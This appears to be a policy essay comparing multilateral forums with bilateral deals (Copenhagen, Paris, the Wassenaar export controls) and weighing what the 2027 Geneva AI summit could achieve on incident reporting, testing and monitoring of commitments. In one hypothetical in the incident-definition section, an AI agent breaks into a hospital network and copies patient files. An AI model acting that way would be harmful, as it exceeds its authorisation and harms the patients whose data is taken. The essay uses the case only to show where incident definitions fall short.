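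Exclusion only partly explains the quarrel. Grenada, speaking for the small island states, called the process legitimate because its prime minister had been in the room, and the African Group also supported the Accord. The leaders could not simply have started earlier, because many developing countries had rejected attempts to move the main disputes into smaller groups, and the United States and China remained deadlocked until almost the end. The Belfer Center's *The International Climate Change Regime* rejects the view that poor chairing was to blame and argues that the UN talks had more fundamental problems.

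The Accord still had an effect. Daniel Bodansky, in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*, published by the American Society of International Law, counts more than ninety countries that had submitted climate plans or asked to join by 10 February 2010. Together they produced over 80% of the world's emissions. The private deal had come too late for the Copenhagen conference, but the next conference, in Cancún in December 2010, adopted most of its substance over Bolivia's lone objection.

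#### Paris

The two largest emitters announced climate targets thirteen months before the Paris conference. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), issued on 12 November, the United States aimed to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. The two countries hoped to encourage others to announce targets.

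The announcement also contained a compromise on an old dispute. Developing countries wanted the states that had been rich in 1992 to bear most of the burden, but the United States would not accept a list that permanently classed China as a developing country. The two governments agreed that responsibilities should differ "in light of different national circumstances". King reports in *Warming relationship between superpowers key as countries work towards global emissions deal* that their negotiators offered this phrase to the other delegations when a conference in Lima ran over time that December. The Lima text used it, and almost the same words are in the Paris Agreement.

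The private bargain, rather than the forum, settled that clause. *Why the U.S.-China Climate Deal Is Bad News for Climate Activists* (Common Dreams, 2015) argues that many developing countries felt they had no option but to accept the wording once China had joined the richer countries. The forum added a good deal on other points. The joint announcement mentioned only the goal of limiting warming to 2°C. The Paris Agreement also commits its parties to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, provides for new national pledges every five years and includes an article on loss and damage that small island states had wanted for years.

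Timing was not the only thing that had changed since Copenhagen:

- Countries now chose their own targets instead of negotiating them with everyone else, as the Center for American Progress explained after Lima. The Copenhagen Accord had already moved in this direction.
- The French hosts invited the heads of government to open the conference, so they did not arrive at the end to rescue it.
- Washington and Beijing both wanted a deal by then, which may explain why they agreed early as well as why Paris succeeded.

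The bilateral deal did not make the remaining negotiations easy. Lima ended two days late, which The Diplomat's *China at the Lima Climate Change Talks* (2014) takes as proof of the deal's limits. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) later called the two countries' leadership "a major contributor" to the outcome, but that is a participant's claim about its own success. The phrase from the joint announcement is firmer evidence of influence because anyone can follow it from text to text. The early deal probably helped the Paris conference, but it is impossible to tell how much by comparing two conferences that differed in so many ways.

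### Blocking and the chip equipment understanding

When one member can block a decision, others have a reason to take the subject elsewhere. The United States apparently kept its norm against commercial theft out of the UN expert group, where China could have blocked it, and raised it directly with China instead. Russia held up the Geneva weapons conference. By contrast, the General Assembly commended the Non-Proliferation Treaty by a vote, and governments that disliked parts of ICANN's accountability plan could not veto it.

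REAIM is the clearest exception. No country could block its texts, but the decisive parties declined to endorse the latest one. The Tunis negotiations are the opposite exception, because they worked by consensus and still produced an agreement.

The 42 member countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. They decide by consensus what goes on the lists, and each member applies the lists through its own export laws. The members include Russia but not China. The founding members agreed in 1996 not to direct the arrangement against any state or group of states.

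In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon of Japan make other essential tools. If the Dutch and Japanese companies had kept selling to China, the restrictions would have taken business from American companies without slowing China down much.

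Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023, but did not publish a text. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July, and the Dutch rules followed in September. Neither country's rules named China as their target.

A proposal in Wassenaar would have needed Russia's consent less than a year after the invasion of Ukraine. That fits the condition, but the three countries also dominated the supply of the equipment. They were close to the smallest workable group and had little need for the other 39 members, so they might well have met alone even if Wassenaar had decided by majority vote.

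Controls on quantum computers are better evidence. In 2024 Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the United States and several other Wassenaar members introduced closely matching controls without a Wassenaar decision. So large a group would normally have added the controls to the common list, and the most likely reason it didn't is that its members could no longer change the list.

Before it stalled, the forum had also listed ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. ASML therefore needed a licence to ship one to China, and the Dutch government had withheld it since 2019. The 2023 understanding added somewhat older machines. Wassenaar therefore still has its lists, but smaller groups are increasingly deciding the controls on the newest items.

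Under consensus rules, some members can block a decision more easily than others. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) makes this point about trade, where members differ in their ability to maintain a veto. In climate talks, Bolivia's objection carried weight in Copenhagen, where several other countries also objected, but a year later in Cancún it objected alone and the chair overruled it. Russia is much harder to overrule in weapons talks because it has the weapons under discussion.

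### A drafting, scientific or monitoring task

ICANN's community wrote most of the plan for the American withdrawal, and the Geneva experts produced a definition of autonomous weapons, which governments had failed to do for years. Bletchley's science report and the network of testing institutes have outlasted the summit's language on catastrophic risk. These forums produced work that others could use later, whether or not the next declaration mentioned it.

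But having a task doesn't guarantee a forum influence over the decisive text. The eighteen-nation committee had the same drafting role in 1963 as in 1968, but in 1963 the three powers wrote a test ban that did not need its verification scheme. The UN expert group on cyber security also had a drafting mandate, but its list of norms never included the one that mattered most to the United States.

Scientific work seems to matter most while governments are still unsure what the problem is. Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, compared talks on child labour, landmines, climate change and other subjects. Outside experts had a chance to influence the talks whenever the main governments lacked knowledge and were unsure of their own preferences. An official body such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had authority from the start,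 whereas the Red Cross had to earn it in the landmine talks. Politics also limited the climate panel's influence, because experts who take sides soon lose the neutrality that makes governments listen.

Monitoring is the least tested of the three tasks, because few of the forums did any. Private groups such as METR checked the promises that companies made in Seoul. A forum can support a private deal in a modest way, as the climate secretariat did after Copenhagen by listing national pledges. Countries that had not negotiated the Accord could register their plans there.

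### Whether control is spreading

If a technology is spreading, two or three powers should find it harder to settle matters alone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty again fits this expectation, since American officials feared that many more countries would build nuclear weapons, and those countries could demand something in return for not doing so. Frontier AI fits as a contrasting case, since computing power remains concentrated in the United States and China, and the larger summits have had little influence on either country.

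The remaining cases are less helpful. Control of the root zone did not spread between 2005 and 2014, yet a broad community wrote the plan for its transfer. Hacking skills had spread widely by 2015, but two presidents still settled the rule on commercial theft. Armed drones are spreading quickly, which gives the Geneva talks more potential objectors.

Spread therefore probably matters only if it makes the large parties need others to join. In the ten-party illustration, the two large parties needed another member once their shares had fallen far enough. They would not have needed one if the newcomers' conduct had not affected them, as was roughly the case with commercial spying between the United States and China.

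### Small groups, great powers and persuasion

The political scientist Miles Kahler coined "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím made it popular. In *Minilateralism* (June 2009), Naím argued that governments should stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite the smallest number that could have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change he put the number at about twenty, because the top twenty polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gases. For trade he suggested the G20, which accounted for 85% of the world economy.

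Naím expected the countries left out to complain that this was undemocratic. He answered that large negotiations had stopped producing results, and that a small group's agreement could be open to anyone willing to follow its rules.

The Copenhagen climate conference tested Naím's idea six months later, when roughly the number of countries he had proposed negotiated a text. Most large emitters soon submitted plans under it. But a handful of other countries kept the conference from adopting it, and the group itself had needed two weeks and a crisis to agree. Naím's figures measure how much of a problem a group accounts for, not whether its members would gain from solving it. Twenty countries that produce 75% of emissions may still include several that would rather let the others make the cuts.

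*Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, raised a different objection, that Naím and his critics had almost ignored normativity and legality. A small group can quickly agree on a rule for itself, but the agreement does not bind anyone else, and other governments may dispute the group's right to speak for them.

#### Control behind formal equality

Daniel Drezner and Richard Steinberg doubt that large forums work as Naím assumes. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Drezner argues that global regulation is effective when the great powers, which he defines by market size, agree on it. If smaller states object, the great powers can move to a club of like-minded countries. If the great powers disagree among themselves, he expects rival standards or standards that exist only on paper. "Enhanced cooperation", which was promised at Tunis and remains unfinished,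 looks like a standard that exists only on paper.

Every member of the trade regime formally has an equal say, but Steinberg argues in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining and concluded them through power-based bargaining, which "invisibly" weighted the consensus. His main example is the Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization in 1995. The United States and the European Community planned to leave the old trade agreement once they had joined the new one. Any country that rejected the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets, so although every country was formally free to refuse, few had an acceptable alternative.

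This account works well for cases where the decisive parties could walk away, as the United States could in Tunis, but less well for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers accepted a limit on the treaty's duration that they had not wanted, and non-nuclear states used that limit to bargain again in 1995. Steinberg could answer that this was still bargaining power, since those states could have built weapons or withheld their signatures. That is probably right, but it means the largest states are not the only ones with power over the result.

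#### Persuasion

Thomas Risse and his colleagues argue that bargaining power alone does not explain negotiations, because even self-interested diplomats have to give reasons that others might accept, and they can become trapped by those reasons. Ulbert and colleagues describe a nuclear power's diplomat who lost a dispute at a review conference because he seemed to question the treaty's duty to disarm. On this view, the weak disarmament article of 1968 mattered more than its wording suggests, because other governments could hold the nuclear powers to it.

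The researchers also found cases where powerful states moved towards the arguments of weaker ones. Moving the landmine talks to a new setting brought in campaign groups, which helped turn a military question into a humanitarian one. In the talks on the International Criminal Court, open meetings helped persuasion more than closed ones did. That complicates Elster's argument for secrecy, though the study did not settle the general question. The researchers often could not learn what happened behind closed doors, and many of the negotiators they interviewed could not remember who had argued what.

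The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the court, which limits what the two cases can show about decisive parties. Persuasion shaped both texts and won over many middle-sized countries, but it did not bind the states most able to ignore the result. A landmine ban still does a lot of good without those states, because each country that stops laying mines protects its own people from injury. A frontier AI treaty would do much less without the United States and China.

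#### Whether excluded states comply less

Others defend large forums by arguing that states are more likely to obey rules they helped to make. Thomas Franck, a lawyer, argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that governments feel drawn to comply with a rule when they believe it came from a proper process. If so, parties who bargain privately may lose the time they saved in negotiations when outsiders have to carry out the terms.

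The cases give this only mixed support. China had no seat on the eighteen-nation committee, rejected the test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. But France, which had a seat and chose not to use it, also kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. India took part in the committee's debates for years and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After Copenhagen, many countries that had not been in the room asked to join the Accord. China, India, Brazil and South Africa, whose leaders had agreed the deal with Obama, at first submitted their plans without expressly associating themselves with it.

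Interests explain most of these decisions better than exclusion does. France and China wanted to develop their weapons, and poorer countries had reason to support an accord that promised climate finance. Franck's argument may be stronger for rules that need years of routine cooperation, such as reporting accidents or keeping export records. A government that resents such a rule can answer slowly without denouncing it. Ulbert and colleagues did not study compliance, so their evidence on persuasion cannot settle this either.

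### Limits of the comparison

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. With only eight cases, or nine if nuclear arms control is split in two, most combinations have no example. The cases are also not independent, because the United States is a decisive party in all but the Australian one. Some of the patterns may therefore reflect American habits rather than anything general about forums.

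The outcomes were also known before anyone chose the cases or the conditions. Knowing how the Non-Proliferation Treaty turned out makes it easy to judge that the draft came "early enough". A fairer test would state the conditions first and apply them to negotiations not picked for their results, such as every arms control or technology agreement of a given decade. Copenhagen, Paris and Wassenaar help a little because they come from outside the original eight, but they too are famous for how they turned out.

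The most serious difficulty is that governments choose what to send to a forum. Suppose a government has ten questions to settle. It keeps the three it cares about most for private talks and takes the other seven to a summit, where delegates change the outcome on four. The summit appears influential even though its delegates changed only what the government was willing to concede. The superpowers did something similar with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They let other states strengthen the articles on peaceful uses and reviews, but excluded promises about the use of their own weapons.

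The opposite bias is also possible. Governments may hand a forum the problems they have already failed to solve, as they did with internet oversight in 2003, and the forum's failures are then weak evidence about its design. The best evidence would come from subjects that a treaty or a vote forced an unwilling government to bring to a forum. Of the eight cases, the 1995 decision on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest. The nuclear powers could not avoid that conference, and they got their permanent extension only alongside a call for a comprehensive test ban.

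## What AI summits can do while the United States and China bargain

Switzerland will host the fifth AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Only one of the five conditions that seem to help a forum clearly holds there: no single government can block the text. The summit is therefore unlikely to change what the United States and China agree about frontier AI. It could still settle technical questions that the two have left open, such as which accidents governments should report to each other, but the Swiss plans are currently too broad to include such a task.

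### The Swiss plans

The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities: using AI to bring prosperity and progress to everyone, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. In August 2026 the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. She coordinates the preparations, recruits prominent participants and suggests possible results.

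The main event in Geneva should cost about CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Britain spent about CHF 43 million on Bletchley, and France spent €13 million on Paris, excluding security, according to UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), internal planning papers from the two ministries in charge. Geneva is cheaper partly because Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers instead of heads of government, which saves several million francs in security and protocol. The summit will also run back-to-back with AI for Good, the ITU's annual AI conference, as NDTV reported. The drawback of inviting ministers is that a minister for digital affairs can endorse a declaration but, unlike Bessent and He, can rarely trade tariffs or chip exports for a promise on AI.

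Companies, foundations and universities cover part of the summit's cost. Under the planning papers, sponsors who paid at least CHF 250,000 would get a place on a panel in the official programme. The government has since ruled that money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results, which may have ended that offer.

Anyone can take part in the preparatory consultations, called "Road to Geneva", but the main summit is by invitation only. Federal offices and outside groups had sent in more than 80 suggestions by late 2025.

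Swiss officials also want to establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions of AI governance, Rediff reported in July. The summits lack such processes. They have no formal procedure for choosing hosts, although by custom the current host has a say in choosing the next. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, after Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Geneva summit seems unlikely to produce a permanent institution. In the speech *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who works on the summit, promised to build on existing forums and argued that no single institution could govern AI.

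Swiss politicians disagree about the agenda for the 2027 Geneva summit. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, told a business audience in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland was the best place to invest in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reported that members of all six parliamentary groups want the government to put global risks at the centre and spend more on the summit. In November one of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had hesitated but was now recommending that parliament accept their motion. A text on the trade website eTrade for all suggests that Geneva should instead concentrate on practical uses of AI and avoid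 the quarrel between people who fear human extinction and people who want unlimited growth.

### The five conditions in Geneva

The United States and China can run an incident channel between themselves without the other governments in Geneva. The United States does want partners for Pax Silica, and China wants them for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives smaller countries some bargaining power. But those countries can use it in bilateral talks, so the condition that the decisive parties need others is mostly unmet.

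Delegates also have no early draft to work from, because the United States and China have published nothing detailed enough to amend and neither has offered to bring a text to Geneva. The Swiss could prepare drafts themselves, since two of their ministries, UVEK and EDA, planned about five working groups to produce declarations or agreements before the summit. The draft budget of December 2025 gave these groups CHF 85,000, less than a quarter of the amount for catering. That figure excludes officials' time, which the ministries' ordinary budgets cover, but it still seems small for long negotiations.

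No government can veto an AI summit declaration. One that dislikes the text can only decline to endorse it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. But a host that wants both the United States and China to sign may remove anything either dislikes before they object.

The Geneva summit does not yet have a technical task. Its priorities cover almost everything about AI, and BAKOM says they are meant to leave room for new developments. The science report and the network of testing institutes do have technical tasks, but their work does not depend on the summit.

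Use of frontier AI is spreading beyond the United States and China, but control of it mostly isn't. With open-weight models, accidents can begin in many countries that can't build a frontier system. Those countries have a reason to want rules but little power to demand them.

### Defining a reportable incident

Ministers could adopt a short list of reportable events, a severity scale and a standard form for recording what a system did, what harm followed and when its operator noticed. The United States and China could use the list to decide when to warn each other, and other countries could do the same.

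Existing definitions of a reportable incident leave gaps. California's law counts a loss of control over a frontier model only if it kills or injures someone. If an American company's agent broke into a Brazilian hospital's network and copied patient files without hurting anybody, the company would not have to report it as a loss of control, although it might have to report it under another heading. Under Triolo's suggestion for the US–China channel, the unauthorised access would be enough to count as an incident.

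In a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some experts supported common terms, warning that different reporting methods would make it hard to assess incidents across borders. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions, and speakers described efforts to widen use of the OECD's classification. In June, the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, also discussed sharing information on incidents.

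Washington and Beijing may prefer vague terms, because a precise list would require them to admit embarrassing accidents. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the two powers cooperated on specific issues, such as responses to incidents with open-weight models. A summit faces the same problem. But other governments still need a definition, since an American or Chinese system can cause harm in any country. Agreeing on one would also let them offer the two powers a finished text. China does not belong to the OECD, so it would probably accept the organisation's terms more readily if it had helped revise them in Geneva.

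### Agreeing how to test models

Two testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. If it completes a dangerous task in 20% of independent attempts, a tester who allows one attempt has a 20% chance of seeing it succeed, while a tester who allows ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An agreed method would specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the scoring, so that one country's institute could rely on another's results.

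Andrey argues in Inside IT that AI companies largely test their own models and that rules will not work without independent measurement. He wants Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to become a recognised tester of AI, and Geneva to become for critical AI what Basel is for large banks. The Basel Committee, which writes standards for bank supervision, began in 1974 as a small group of central banks from rich countries, and its standards have no legal force until governments adopt them. An AI equivalent would look more like a small standing committee than a summit of 90 countries, though a summit could set one up.

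The July participants also generally wanted independent evaluation beyond the government institutes. Several thought it should be continuous, because models change after release. But rival methods may emerge. At AI for Good in July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources, while the United States belongs to the existing network of institutes, which Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates. A summit that both countries attend is one of the few places where their experts could compare methods.

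Even with a good method, testers need access to the model. The voluntary American review gives other governments no access to models before release. Swiss or Brazilian testers would often have to wait until release, which would be too late to prevent some kinds of harm. They could still test open-weight models and the products that their own hospitals and public offices were about to buy. Andrey expects trust to become the main criterion for such purchases. If he is right, buyers could insist on results from the agreed test, and companies that wanted the contracts would have to cooperate.

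### Bringing hardware suppliers together

Middle powers, influential countries with less weight than the United States or China, have the most leverage where they control something AI developers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines used to produce AI chips, and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialised memory those chips use. If such countries acted together, they could ask for something in return for supporting American export controls, such as early notice of new rules or copies of incident warnings. The group would need to include most of the alternative suppliers, because if South Korea held back memory by itself, American companies would try to buy more from Micron, an American competitor.

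Published support for a suppliers' coalition is weaker than for the other tasks. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the programme for an official pre-summit conference on 10 November, describes middle powers as increasingly dependent on infrastructure and models they do not control. It mentions American export controls on frontier models in early 2026 as one of the shocks that made this urgent. The organisers planned to study what other middle powers were doing and work towards recommendations for Switzerland, but they did not propose a suppliers' coalition.

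The United States has done more to organise these countries than they have done themselves. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, joined Pax Silica in June, so it now belongs to a group led by the government it would have to bargain with. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which several participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer. Many of its signatories wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

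Washington could retaliate against a coalition by restricting that access further. ASML also depends on American components, and most of the suppliers depend on the United States for their defence. A threat to stop deliveries would therefore probably split the group, and asking to be consulted would risk much less. The United States has some reason to agree to consultation, because its chip controls would be weaker without Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The summit's open sessions would be a poor place to negotiate this, since most of the countries there buy chips and want more of them. The suppliers could meet separately while their ministers were in Geneva.

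### Publishing which promises were kept

A public register could list every earlier commitment, who made it, the evidence that they had kept it and the date of the last check. Publishing it a few weeks before each summit would give companies that had missed their deadlines a reason to catch up. The Paris deadline may have given some companies a similar reason in early 2025.

METR already does a simple version of this for the companies' safety frameworks. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reported that the Swiss parliamentarians want verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent. This is close to the idea, but they were talking about Geneva's own results. The July participants complained that outsiders see little of how companies manage risk beyond their published frameworks and reports on individual models. They suggested separating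 what companies should tell the public from what they should tell evaluators, and a register could make the same separation.

A host has little reason to embarrass its guests or sponsors. UVEK and EDA named IBM among the companies that had expressed interest in supporting the summit, and the 2028 host, the United Arab Emirates, is home to the Technology Innovation Institute. Neither IBM nor the institute had published a full safety framework by late 2025. The hosts could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the register to an independent team, as Britain did with the science report, and limiting it to facts that anyone can check.

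Companies might respond by making vaguer promises. Whoever keeps a register could mark these as unverifiable, but could not make companies replace them with more specific ones.

### What to leave to the two powers

There is a good case for letting Washington and Beijing run the incident channel themselves. A warning may reveal security flaws, company secrets or details of military systems, which neither government would discuss in front of 90 others. Two governments can also change a reporting threshold within days, while the summits meet about once a year. If ministers in Geneva tried to write the channel's rules, either power could use their debate as an excuse to delay.

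The case is weaker for definitions and testing methods. The two powers have published no terms for either, and their talks could end when the trade truce does. Other governments need common definitions and tests for their own purposes and can start work on them without the two powers. These governments also have reason to doubt that the two powers will protect their interests, since the United States issued its November chip rule without their agreement.

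### Welcoming a deal from outside

If the United States and China reach a deal before June, they may ask the ministers in Geneva to welcome it. The Swiss would be tempted to agree, because it would give their summit a prominent result. But welcoming the deal could make its terms look like a global standard, even if nobody else had been able to change them.

Such approval is not always harmful. When the G20 repeated the US–China promise on commercial theft in 2015, other governments gained a norm they could cite against either country. A deal that denied chips or models to third countries would be more like the version of the ten-party example in which the pair gains but the group as a whole loses.

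Ministers could respond without fully approving or rejecting the text. They could ask to see it by a certain date and welcome only the parts they had discussed, or they could "take note" of it, as the climate delegates did in Copenhagen. Either response might annoy the two powers, but neither would suggest that the summit had shaped the terms.

### Countries that bear the costs

The six countries that the November chip rule affects most can object to Washington separately, but in Geneva they could publish a joint estimate of the costs and ask for the same exemptions. They have some leverage because American companies want data centre sites and customers there. The Emirates, one of the six, also has a say in the agenda for 2028, but it has an exception for preapproved companies, so its government has less reason than Malaysia's to join a common complaint.

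Countries with neither data centres nor essential supplies have less to bargain with. Rösti said in July that developing countries' participation would be one of Switzerland's themes for 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report a worry that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation will together split the debate further into two camps. Some participants also thought that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises.

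A government with few engineers and little computing power may gain more from a model it can use now than from joining a debate about incident thresholds. If the Swiss want such a government to support common definitions or tests, they may have to offer training or computing time in return.
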